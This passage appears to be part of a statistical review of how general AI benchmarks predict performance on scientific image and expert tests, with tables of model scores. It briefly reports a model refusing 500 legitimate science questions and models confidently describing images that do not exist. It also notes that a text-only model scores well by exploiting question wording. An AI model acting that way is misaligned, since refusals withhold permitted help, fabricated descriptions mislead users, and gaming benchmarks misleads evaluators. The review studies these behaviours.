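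The study is dated, since its best models are weak by present standards. Even at the time there was a counterexample, a version of CLIP that outscored all 19 models on both ImageNet (85.4%) and the camera traps (83.4%). The paper doesn't show whether the slopes would have stayed flat for models trained on far more varied images.

BioBench lists too few models to give a stable slope between ImageNet and BioBench scores. For the six models above 75% on ImageNet, the slope is 0.2. Without BioCLIP 2 it is 1.4, which would mean that a gain on ImageNet comes with a larger gain on BioBench.

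### Ten text models and eleven expert tests

Chemistry and medicine have expert-written tests for individual subfields, which allow the same comparison for language models. In *SciCustom*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ranked ten models on eleven such tests, six from the chemistry collection ChemBench and five from the health questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They then ranked the same models on general tests and measured how closely the rankings agreed. All of these tests are text only.

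The researchers were promoting their own solution, a method that assembles tests on request. It draws on about two million existing questions and answers, which a small language model has tagged with 641 scientific topics. When a user asks for a test of organic chemistry, for example, three large models vote on the ten most relevant topics. The program then retrieves matching questions, picks 100 that represent the rest, and converts them to multiple choice, without an expert writing anything.

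The table gives the rank correlation of each expert test with GPQA, the general test of graduate-level science, and with the made-to-order test.

| Expert test | Questions | GPQA | Made to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic chemistry | 429 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Nutrition | 179 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Physical chemistry | 165 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Analytical chemistry | 152 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Inorganic chemistry | 92 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
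| Human aging | 86 | −0.10 | 0.49 |
| Materials science | 84 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Anatomy | 79 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Medical genetics | 54 | −0.09 | 0.42 |
| Virology | 46 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Technical chemistry | 40 | 0.03 | 0.86 |

GPQA's median correlation was 0.21, and some other general tests did worse. SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, had correlations of −0.67, −0.69 and −0.78 with analytical chemistry, inorganic chemistry and materials science, so models that scored higher on it tended to score lower in those subjects. The made-to-order test correlated more strongly than every alternative with ten of the eleven expert tests, and it ranked the same model first as the experts' test did on eight.

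Xie and colleagues' study of MMLU found a correlation of 0.98 between virology and general ability, while the corresponding correlation for GPQA in Gu and colleagues' study is −0.11. The two results are compatible because Xie and colleagues had thousands of models and smoothed the subject scores. Gu and colleagues had ten capable models from about the same period, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so range restriction strongly affects their result.

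Ten models is also a very small sample. With ten models, the rank correlation between two unrelated tests will exceed 0.65 in absolute value about one time in twenty, and only one of GPQA's eleven correlations does. The 95% interval around a measured correlation of 0.21 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.7, so the general test could be useless as a predictor or rather good.

The expert tests are noisy themselves. On a 40-question test, a model that gets 60% right has a standard error of nearly eight points. If the true scores of the ten models also have a standard deviation of about eight points, half of the variance in their measured scores is sampling noise, and even a perfect predictor of the true scores would correlate with the test at only about 0.7. In line with this, GPQA's average correlation in the table is 0.45 with the five tests that have more than 90 questions and 0.07 with the six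 smaller ones. However, the smaller tests include four of the five health tests, so the gap could be due to subject rather than test size.

Puzzled that their method did poorly on materials science, Gu and colleagues ranked the ten models on a second test of the field, MatSci-NLP, which has 9,466 classification questions. Its rank correlation with the 84 materials questions in ChemBench was only 0.31. GPQA's correlation with the same ChemBench questions was 0.21, and ten models are too few to distinguish the two figures. Gu and colleagues suggest that materials science is so broad that two tests can cover unrelated parts of it, which is plausible. The small number of ChemBench questions and the similarity of the models would also lower the correlation.

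Whatever its cause, disagreement between specialist tests changes what a low correlation means. A general test cannot fairly be faulted for missing "ability in materials science" if two tests written by specialists don't agree on which models have it. Studies that compare a general test with a single specialist test, as BioBench does, leave out this control. A general test should be judged by whether it agrees with a specialist test less than a second specialist test does. In the one field where this has been checked here, the difference is 0.1.

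The made-to-order test's question pool includes parts of MMLU-Pro, the source of the five health tests. Gu and colleagues removed the overlapping questions, but a shared style may still raise the agreement. Three master's students checked 50 of the test's chemistry questions and judged 92% correct but only 70% relevant to the subject requested.

### Rankings that depend on the image or the marking

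A general test could also fail because there is no single order of models to predict. Lau and colleagues report the VIALS scores by type of image, and the leader changes from one type to the next:

| Type of image | Best model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary trees | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5 |
| Plasmid maps | Muse Spark 1.2 | 38.1 |
| Protein structures | Muse Spark 1.2 | 33.3 |
| Flow cytometry | Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 | 33.3 |
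| Small molecules | GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.7 |
| Gels and blots | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | 30.4 |
| Cell counting | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, joint first overall, scores 15.9% on protein structures, less than half of Muse Spark 1.2's score. This doesn't show that the overall ranking is useless to structural biologists, because there are only about 21 questions on protein structures. If the two models' results differ on a fifth of them, the margin of error on the gap is about 19 points, which is larger than the 17-point gap itself. Across seven groups of this size, several different models would take the lead by chance alone. The table is a reason to write more questions about protein structures, but not yet a basis for choosing a model by image type.

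The ranking of models can also change with the grading criteria. *SIN-Bench* (2026), from Tsinghua University and several partner institutions, tested eight multimodal models on whole scientific papers, including text and figures, from 12 disciplines. In one of its four tasks, the model must answer a question and list the figures and passages that support the answer. An automated grader compares the model's explanation of each figure with a reference. The score also depends on whether the model found the right figures and put them in the right order, with order measured by Kendall's tau.

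GPT-5 gave the most accurate answers, at 0.767 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Gemini 3 Pro had the best average over all the tasks, at 0.566, because GPT-5 was weaker at pointing to the evidence. The better model therefore depends on whether a reader wants a quick answer or has to check it, and no single general score can rank the models correctly for both uses. The scores also partly reflect how well models follow instructions, since several open-weight models failed to produce the evidence list in the required form and often got invalid scores. Other AI models drafted the questions and the reference evidence, and people audited them, so the reference reflects what those models select as good support.

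### The current leading models

Artificial Analysis publishes both a general index and VIALS-AA, its own run of VIALS in which models can use code and image tools, so the comparison can be repeated with current models. Version 5 of the index, announced on October 27 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), weights office work, coding, science and general knowledge equally. The image scores date from November 6 (Artificial Analysis, *VIALS-AA*, 2026) and count a task only if the model solves it in all three attempts. Four models have scores in both announcements.

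| Model | General index | Rank | VIALS-AA (%) | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 1 | 61 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 2 | 63 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | 3 | 59 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 4 | 45 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so rho is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Five of the six pairs are in the same order, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

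With only four models, a rho of 0.8 is weak evidence that the general index predicts VIALS-AA scores. Four of the 24 possible orders give a rho at least that high, so two unrelated tests would agree this well one time in six. Most of the agreement comes from Kimi, which is far behind on both. Among the other three models, rho is 0.5. They are within three points of each other on the index and within four on VIALS-AA, where the margin of error on a gap between two models is about seven points.

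The correlation depends even more on the missing model, Gemini 4 Carbon. It leads VIALS-AA with 64%, but the index announcement gives a score for Gemini 4 Argon (50) and not for Carbon. If Carbon also had 50, it would be fourth of five on the index and first on the images. The squared differences would then add up to 14, and rho would fall to 0.3. If Carbon led the index as well, rho would be 0.9, so the two rankings could be barely related or nearly the same depending on that one score. Carbon shares the lead on the firm's MMMU-Pro results, so a general test with images might have predicted its lead on VIALS-AA where a mainly textual index could not.

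Kimi K3.1 Pro gives the clearest sign that a model can do well at professional work without doing equally well at reading scientific images. In GDPval-AA, models produce reports, spreadsheets and similar files, and a panel of AI judges compares them in pairs. Artificial Analysis lists Kimi at an Elo rating of 1856 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, which means Opus would win about 51% of the comparisons. The margins of error are about 26 points either way, so the two are level. On VIALS-AA, Opus is 16 points ahead, more than twice the margin of error.

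The general index also depends on which tests it includes. Version 5 dropped GDPval-AA and two other tests and added new ones in coding and science. According to Artificial Analysis, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader widened from 3 points to 12. Within a week, a laboratory relying on the index could have gone from judging an open model nearly as good as the best to judging it far behind, even though no model had changed.

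## Experiments that change the image, the tools or the number of attempts

A low correlation between two tests does not show why they rank models differently. The cause could be the images, the subject, the marking or chance. Researchers can separate these causes by changing only one part of the task. For example, they might ask a model about a plotted spectrum, then repeat the question with the values typed out. If the score rises, the model had the knowledge and lost points reading the plot. If the score stays low, better image reading would not have helped.

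Such comparisons still need enough questions. If the change alters a fifth of the results, a set of 20 questions leaves a margin of error of about ±20 points.

### The same chemistry as an image and as text

In *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (2024), Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues introduced MaCBench, a set of 1,155 questions on chemistry and materials science. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B Vision five times each. For some tasks, they also wrote a version that gives the image's information as text. The table shows the four models' average score and the score expected from guessing. Three of the tasks use X-ray diffraction patterns, in which the positions and heights of the peaks identify a crystal.

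| Task | Image (%) | Text (%) | Guessing, image (%) | Guessing, text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the highest diffraction peak | 74 | 100 | 23 | 26 |
| Calculate a crystal's volume | 80 | 90 | 2 | 2 |
| Match a pattern to a crystal type | 38 | 56 | 25 | 35 |
| Rank the three highest peaks | 29 | 37 | 23 | 25 |
| Read a table of compositions | 53 | 72 | 29 | 63 |

Models scored higher with text than with images on every task. Alampara and colleagues highlight a relative gain of nearly 35% on finding the highest peak, where the average score rose from 74% to 100%. Two thirds of that gain comes from Llama, which went from 30% to 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100% with both text and images, so one model could already do this task from the image in 2024.

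The composition tables are a weaker comparison because the image and text versions differed in more than format. Guessing scored 29% on the image version and 63% on the text version. The models scored 24 points above guessing with images and only 9 points above it with text.

Ranking three peaks was hard in either format. With the values written out, the models still scored only 37%, and Claude scored lower than it did with the image (39% against 46%). Most of the difficulty therefore comes after the models have read the values.

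Alampara and colleagues varied the number of steps in a task while using the same images. The models found the highest peak 74% of the time but ranked three peaks correctly only 29% of the time. They calculated a crystal's volume correctly 80% of the time, but its density, which also requires the mass of the atoms, only 33% of the time. The results are less clear for adsorption isotherms, curves showing how much gas a porous material takes up as the pressure rises. The models did worse at ordering several materials by capacity than at comparing them (70% against 87%), but for adsorption strength and working capacity they scored two or three points higher on ordering than on comparing.

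Scores also changed when Alampara and colleagues replaced technical terms in the questions with plain language. The score for ordering materials by adsorption strength rose from 60% to 87%, while the score for comparing capacities fell from 87% to 69%. Each of these sets has about 20 questions, so changes this large may partly be chance. They are also as large as most of the gaps between image and text, so any single row of the table is weak evidence.

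### A 2026 version of the experiment

In *ChemArgus*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and harder problems from competition chemistry, textbooks and research papers. They wrote a description of every figure, covering what a competent reader would take from it. Seven models attempted the problems with the images and again with only the descriptions. Scores are the share of rubric points a model earns when it answers a whole problem at once.

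| Model | Images (%) | Descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.5 | 46.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 29.3 | 36.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.5 | 34.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 27.3 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.2 | 29.8 |

Four models lost 6.5 to 7.7 points when they had to read the images themselves, and the other three gained up to 2 points. So reading images still lowers scores, but now only for some models.

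The order of the models changed little. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.86, and only three of the 21 pairs swap places. Two of those swaps involve Grok 4.6, which gains nothing from the descriptions and so falls behind Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3. Here, the ranking on text predicts the ranking on images well. But both columns use the same problems, subject and marking, so a general text test would probably predict it less well.

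The descriptions may not match the images exactly. A description of what a competent reader would notice already includes some interpretation, which favors text, and it can also omit details. Guo and colleagues ran a third version in which the model could question Qwen3-VL, a separate image-reading model. GLM-5.2 scored 28.5 points higher in this version than with the written descriptions. Such a large gain would be surprising if the descriptions had contained everything relevant. Claude Opus 5, however, scored 15.4 points lower in the same comparison.

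Guo and colleagues also varied how they presented each problem, which is a chain of questions that build on one another. With images, the seven models averaged 34.8% when they answered the whole chain at once, 39.7% when they got the questions one at a time, and 42.1% when they also got the correct answer to the preceding question. Replacing the model's own earlier answer with the correct one added only 2.4 points, which suggests that the models lose most of the points on individual questions rather than through mistakes carried over from earlier ones.

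The image penalty also depends on how the problem is presented, even for one model on one set of problems. Claude Opus 5 did 7.7 points better with descriptions than with images on whole problems, but 3.2 points better with images when it answered each step separately and was given the correct preceding result.

### Tasks with files

The gap is larger on OpenAI's LifeSciBench, the expert-written test of biology and drug research, but that result compares different tasks and doesn't come from a paired experiment. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks and 28.1% of the tasks with files or links. GPT-5.5 passed 29.9% and 21.9%, respectively.

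Liu and colleagues suggest that using files remains a major bottleneck. But the tasks with files differ from those without, and scientists may attach files mainly to their harder questions. Many of the files are spreadsheets or DNA sequences, so the gap in scores doesn't measure how well models read images. Isolating the effect of files would require giving the models the same tasks with the relevant file contents typed into the request, which may be impossible for a large dataset.

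The difference between the two models is easier to interpret, because both attempted the same tasks. GPT-Rosalind led GPT-5.5 by 15 points on text-only tasks and by 6 points on tasks with files or links. A laboratory that works mostly with files would therefore gain much less from choosing GPT-Rosalind than the overall pass rates suggest.

### Taking the image away

A stricter experiment removes the image and leaves the question unchanged. MMMU-Pro used this idea to drop questions that text-only models could usually answer. The filtering relied on models from 2024, and newer ones know more and may have seen the published questions in training.

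In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four newer models questions from six image and video benchmarks without the pictures or any mention that they were missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy, and they often described the missing pictures in detail. On a separate set of 200 questions without images, the models confidently described nonexistent pictures more than 60% of the time.

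GPT-5.1's accuracy fell in most categories when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess, compared with when they left the image out without saying so. Test makers who ask a model to guess in order to find questions that can be answered without the image will therefore probably miss some.

Asadi and colleagues published enough detail on three models and three tests to compare scores with and without images. MicroVQA tests microscopy for biologists and MedXpertQA-MM tests clinical medicine. Both have five answer options, so guessing earns 20%. The third test is the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, where guessing earns 25%. The last column gives scores with images on a cleaned test, which excludes every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image.

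| Test | Model | With images (%) | Without images (%) | Cleaned test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 72.8 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 67.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 68.2 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 23.2 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 22.1 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 15.4 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 52.3 |
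| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 39.1 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 41.1 |

Without images, all three models still scored much higher than guessing would, so a score of 65% on a medical image test does not mean that the model reads 65% of medical images correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model with images, was the worst without them on all three tests. It gained 36 to 40 points from the images, about twice as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its lead therefore comes from the images, not from better guessing, although its score without them could be low partly because it more often said that it had no picture. On MicroVQA, it scored 32 points without images and gained 37 from them, which doesn't fit the claim by Asadi and colleagues that every model scored more without the images than the images added.

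Cleaning the tests lowered most scores sharply and removed about three quarters of the questions. Many of the removed questions were probably sound, because if three models guess at random among five options, at least one of them is right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. With four options the figure is 58%. All three models also get the remaining questions wrong when they rely on the text, so any of them that ignored the image and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. The cleaned scores are therefore too harsh a measure of how well the models see.

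The cleaned tests are more useful for ranking. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. The other two models swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM, and Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that guessing had inflated the original rankings. But after the swaps the two models were only 1.1 points apart on 428 questions and 2.0 points apart on 514, with margins of error of about four points, so the evidence for a real change of order is weak. Leaked answers inflate these scores a lot but seem to have little effect on the order, at least among three models from two companies.

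### Medical and school science images

The wording of a test can give away answers even if experts check every image. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a very large set of questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On questions it had not seen, this model beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could only have learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written. Any developer who trains a model on the public questions could raise its score through the same patterns without making it better at reading X-rays.

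*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaced each X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. When asked whether a finding was present, most of the systems that had been using the image then either gave no answer or said "no". They kept 25% to 41% of their correct answers, because "no" is sometimes right. Gemma-4-26B often declined, replying to 1,562 of the cat photographs that it could not answer "because there is no chest". Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 87% of its correct answers with either replacement, and LLaVA-Med-7B, a model trained for medicine, kept all of them.

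A model can keep most of its correct answers in this way without using clues in the question. With no image, Mistral answered "yes" to only 1.6% of the questions about findings, so it would keep most of its correct answers if most of them were originally "no". The study's image-only system, which cannot use clues in the wording, tended to give the opposite answer. It answered "yes" to most of the noise images and kept 65% of its correct answers. The share of correct answers kept therefore depends on the model's default answer as well as on whether it uses the image.

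One way to measure such defaults is to show the model only the answer options. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes four versions of each question: with image and text, with the image alone, with the text alone, and with only the answer options. A model that beats chance on the last version must be using something in the options, such as an answer that is longer or more plausible than the rest.

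Test makers can largely prevent models from answering correctly without the image. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a test on CT and MRI scans, accuracy fell close to chance when the scans were removed. Without them, MedGemma-4B, a medical model, chose "no pathology seen" almost every time, so it looked accurate on healthy patients but failed on sick ones. GPT-5 spread its guesses across the options.

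The effect of removing images also depends on the subject. *DISSECT* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) collected 12,000 school-level questions and had people remove those that seemed answerable without the picture. Without the images, the models still kept an average of 68% of their score in biology, but only 37% in chemistry. GPT-5 fell from 78.3% to 51.2% in biology and from 71.2% to 24.3% in chemistry. Guessing among four options would earn 25%, so much of the remaining chemistry score may be luck. A model can recall which heart chamber receives blood from the body without seeing a diagram, but it can't name a drawn molecule without the drawing. A general test with many biology diagrams may therefore reward textbook knowledge more than it seems to.

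Kukreja and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, in which people added labels to the atoms, bonds or organs in the picture. GPT-5's chemistry score rose from 71.2% to 79.1%. Perfect reading of the image would thus fix only some of its errors, and the remaining errors, about 21% of answers, come from knowledge or reasoning. In another version, each model described the picture and then answered from that description, without the image. The open models gained 7.8 points in chemistry on average, while GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than one. The open models evidently picked up details that they failed to use when they answered directly. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have closed since.

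### Adding tools

The best models scored only 26.5% on VIALS, the test of biotechnology images, when they had to answer directly from the image. Lau and colleagues then let seven of the models run code to crop, enlarge and measure the images before answering the same 161 questions. The table shows average accuracy over three attempts. Every model ran in OpenCode, an open-source program that lets a model use such tools.

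| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5 | 40.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5 | 60.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.5 | 35.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9 | 64.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 20.5 | 45.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8 | 7.0 |

Six of the seven models improved, four of them by 25 points or more. The models didn't learn any biology between the two runs, so they must already have had much of the knowledge they needed but failed to extract the evidence from the image. Even the best model still failed about a third of the tasks. The remaining failures came mostly from misreading scientific conventions and from gaps in knowledge.

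The tools also changed the models' ranking. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.36, and it drops to about zero without GLM-4.6V, which is last on both. GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first without tools but came fifth of the seven with them. The ranking changed partly because the six models other than GLM-4.6V scored within six points of one another without tools, too close for 161 questions to separate. Scores with tools ranged from 35% to 66%, so those differences are easier to trust. The choice of program matters too, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached 49.1% in Codex, OpenAI's own software for running agents.

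Lau and colleagues regard the scores without tools as more important, because scientists can read these images without software and because tools multiplied the amount of text the models processed by 10 to 432 times. The increase in text is a fair reason, but the comparison with scientists is less convincing. In one error printed in the paper, four of the ten models in the main test called two protein bands equally dark. The correct answer ranks one above the other because densitometry, software that measures the darkness of bands, measured it as 5% darker. Many biologists would also want the software for that comparison.

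For VIALS-AA, Artificial Analysis runs the same tasks in Stirrup, its own open-source program for agents. In the November results, models that made more tool calls did not reliably score higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many calls as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60%, compared with 59% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Cost per task ranged from $0.02 for GPT-6 Luna to $1.77 for Grok 4.7. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.06 per task, about a thirtieth as much as Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 61%.

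### One spot on a gel

Artificial Analysis published records of the models' work on several tasks. One task shows a gel on which each protein appears as a spot, and lighter proteins travel farther down. A vertical scale gives the mass in kilodaltons (kDa). An arrow labelled "22" points to a faint spot, and the model has to give the spot's mass range. The correct answer is 40–50 kDa.

GPT-6 Astra opened the image, enlarged it four times, looked again and answered 40–50, all in six turns and without measuring anything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns. It cropped the area around the spot, increased the contrast, located the marks on the scale, and calculated the mass at several heights in the picture:

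| Point in the image | Pixel row, from the top | Mass (kDa) |
|---|---|---|
| Center of the printed "22" | 159.0 | 53.0 |
| Tip of the arrow | 168.5 | 49.7 |
| Center of the spot | 172.0 | 48.7 |
| Lower edge of the spot | 174.0 | 48.1 |

The calculation assumes that the logarithm of the mass falls linearly with distance down the gel. Between the label and the spot, the mass drops from 53.0 to 48.7 kDa over 13 rows, or about 0.65% per row. A mass of 50 kDa therefore lies at about row 168, nine rows below the center of the label and four rows above the center of the spot. The image is 409 rows high, so an error of about four rows, or 1% of its height, would be enough to change the answer.

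Grok 4.7 used 27 turns and looked at 20 images, adding grids, guide lines and labels. Its measurements were good. In its last annotated picture, the arrow tip lies on the 50 kDa line, within half a row of where Claude's calculation puts it. Yet it answered 50–70 kDa and cited the label and its arrow as the reason. Artificial Analysis concludes that it probably took the range from the printed label instead of the faint spot. The label lies at 53 kDa, so carefully measuring the label instead of the spot would give this wrong answer.

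The final answer "50–70 kDa" doesn't show whether the model misread the scale, missed the spot or misunderstood how gels work. The record of its steps rules out most of these explanations. It also shows why extra tool calls may not help, since Grok used its additional checks to measure the position more precisely but was still measuring the wrong thing.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

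Without tools, the models in the original VIALS study solved at most about 40% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, and fewer than 17% in all three. VIALS-AA's main score counts only tasks solved in all three attempts, because a scientist cannot rely on a result that changes between runs. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 103 of the 161 tasks, or 64%, two more than GPT-6 Astra.

The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro depends on whether a model must solve a task once or every time. Both solve about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Astra solves 63% every time and Kimi only 45%. So Astra's results vary between attempts on about 12% of the tasks, and Kimi's on about 30%.

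These figures also limit how high or low each model's average accuracy on a single attempt can be. A hit-or-miss task is one the model solved in one or two of its three attempts, so it adds between a third and two thirds of a task to the average. Kimi's average accuracy must therefore be between 45 + 10 = 55% and 45 + 20 = 65%, and Astra's between 67% and 71%.

| Scoring rule | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (%) |
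|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | about 75 | about 75 |
| Average of three attempts | 67–71 | 55–65 |
| Solved every time | 63 | 45 |

The same answers from the same models give either a tie or an 18-point lead, depending on the scoring rule. A scientist who can check an answer quickly, for instance by measuring one band, may accept a model that is right in one of three tries. Someone who wants to process thousands of images without looking at them needs the strict score, and even 64% is far too low for that. Claude Opus 5's 65.8% on VIALS with tools is an average over attempts, so it can't be compared directly with Gemini 4 Carbon's 64% and doesn't show that the older model is ahead.

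Repeating a question can reveal unstable answers, but three matching answers can still be wrong, because a model can misread the same label each time. The models' own confidence was a poor guide in the original study. Lau and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. In the seven models that gave enough low ratings to compare, answers rated 4 or 5 were 6 to 20 points more accurate than the others. But no model was right on more than about 30% of its high-confidence answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the two top scorers without tools, rated more than 96% of its answers 4 or 5.

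## Models trained for science compared with general models

Developers who want a model for biology or astronomy usually take a finished general model, called the base model, and train it further on papers, images or worked problems from the field. If specialist skill were separate from general ability, these science-trained models should outscore general models on tests in their own fields, even general models that score higher on other tests. One recent study compares science-trained models with a wide range of general ones. Three others also compare them with their base models or close substitutes.

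### Expert questions about real experiments

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SEE, a benchmark of 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Doctoral students and researchers with a master's degree or a doctorate contributed the questions. Each question comes with experimental evidence such as a protein blot, a spectrum or an electron micrograph. The answers are based on peer-reviewed papers or the contributors' own experiments, and at least two specialists checked each question.

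The team has published two sets of results. The second adds newer models.

| | August 2026 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Science-trained models, average | 22.2% (4 models) | 25.0% (4 models) |
| General models, average | 34.9% (15 models) | 37.3% (24 models) |
| Best score without tools | 48.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 54.9% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Best score with tools | 52.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 56.1% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

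The later averages match the individual scores that Han and colleagues publish. The gap between the groups is about 12 points in both versions, but the later one replaces S1-VL with the newer Intern-S2, so all four science-trained models now belong to the Intern family. They score 16.3%, 22.0%, 29.0% and 32.8%, a wider spread than the gap between the groups. Intern-S2, the best of them, beats eight of the 24 general models. An average over four related models is weak evidence about scientific training as a whole, and Han and colleagues say that their comparison does not separate its effect from the effects of model size or settings.

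Prior exposure to the answers probably does not explain why the leading models did best. Han and colleagues withheld 67 questions that use unpublished data. The three best models got 42 to 45 of these right (63–67%), compared with 52–54% on the published questions.

Refusals distort some of the scores. Claude Opus 5.5 declined 500 questions, and Han and colleagues count a refusal as a wrong answer, so its score is 30.6%. On the 616 questions it did answer, it got 55.5% right. Leaving it out raises the general models' average by only 0.3 points, but how its refusals are counted matters a lot for ranking. Five models have scores on both SEE and Artificial Analysis's general index. The rank correlation between the two is −0.3 if refusals count as errors, and 0.7 if Opus 5.5 is scored only on the questions it answered. The 55.5% score behind the second figure is too high if the questions Opus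 5.5 refused were harder than average.

Han and colleagues also used two AI models to sort wrong answers by cause, and experts reviewed the labels. In a typical model, about 33% of errors came from reading the image imprecisely, and about 22% came from relying on prior knowledge that the image contradicts. The share of prior-knowledge errors was 40–41% in three of the four Intern models, but 20% in Seed2.1 Pro, a general model that scores one point above Intern-S2. Further training on scientific text may give a model more knowledge and make it more likely to rely on that knowledge. However, the share was only 24% in the fourth Intern model, which doesn't fit this explanation, so the tendency may be specific to particular models.

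### What tools added on SEE

Eleven general models answered the questions again with web search, and ten could also run code. All eleven improved; for example, Qwen3.8 Flash rose from 36.6% to 45.5% and GPT-5.5 from 41.3% to 48.9%. The three models already above 50% gained least, at 1.3 points or less. GPT-6 Astra corrected 53 answers but got 52 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, for a net gain of one question.

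These gains are much smaller than on VIALS, where four models gained 25 points or more from tools. SEE questions mainly require a conclusion from the evidence, while many VIALS questions require a measurement or a count, which a model can get by using code.

The results with search also bear on what scientific training could add, because a search can supply facts that a model would otherwise have to learn. Han and colleagues found that looking up a fact corrected a wrong answer in 340 of 12,276 attempts, or under 3%. Missing facts therefore seem to explain few of the general models' failures on SEE, though the true share is probably higher, since a model may search badly or misuse what it finds. When tools made an answer worse, the most common reason was that the model gave too much weight to what it had retrieved or computed and too little to the data in the question.

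### Astronomy models and their general counterparts

Measuring the effect of specialist training requires comparing a specialist model with the model it started from, because an average over unrelated models cannot show that effect. Lama and colleagues make this comparison for three astronomy models on 204 text-only Olympiad questions.

| Astronomy model | Score (%) | General counterpart | Score (%) | Difference |
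|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstroSage 70B | 33.3 | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 26.0 | +7.4 |
| AstroSage 8B | 10.0 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7 | +8.3 |
| AstroLLaMA 3 8B | 8.3 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 12.0 | −3.7 |

Each science model is compared with the nearest general model that the researchers tested, which may not be the exact model it was trained from. The second row is the least reliable comparison. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower than a Llama with one billion parameters (3.4%). The 8B model's name lacks the word "Instruct", so it is probably the version from before Meta trained it to follow instructions. AstroSage 8B may therefore have gained most of its 8.3 points by learning to answer questions at all. It scored below Llama 3 8B Instruct, an older general model of the same size.

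The 70B pair is a cleaner comparison because both models had been trained to follow instructions. AstroSage 70B scored 7.4 points higher than its Llama counterpart (15 marks out of 204), slightly more than the margin of error of about six points. Astronomy training may not be the only cause, since AstroSage's developers describe it as a reasoning model, and practice at working through problems helps in any field. The second grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also re-marked AstroSage 70B but not the Llama model, so it isn't known whether a different grader would find the same gain.

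The lead of the best general models is much larger than this gain. GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as much as AstroSage 70B. GPT-OSS 120B, whose weights anyone can download, scored nearly twice as much (65.4%), so wanting to run a model on one's own machines is not by itself a reason to prefer the astronomy model. Five of the study's eight authors also worked on AstroSage, which makes their finding that general models do better more convincing than it would be from a rival group. Lama and colleagues do not draw a general conclusion about specialist training from this result, because nobody has yet given the same astronomy training to one of the strongest current models.

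### What medical training adds to image reading

By far the largest set of paired comparisons covers medical and biological images. *MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) combines 410 public datasets covering 35 types of image, from X-rays to electron micrographs. Models have to name what an image or a marked region shows, or find an object and draw a box around it. The benchmark leaves out datasets that developers often use to train medical models.

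For the multiple-choice naming tasks, D'Cunha and colleagues report the share of questions that a medical model got right and its base model got wrong, and the share for the reverse. The first share minus the second is the medical model's gain in accuracy, since questions that both models got right or both got wrong don't affect the difference.

| Medical model | Base model | Only the medical model right (%) | Only the base model right (%) | Gain in points |
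|---|---|---|---|---|
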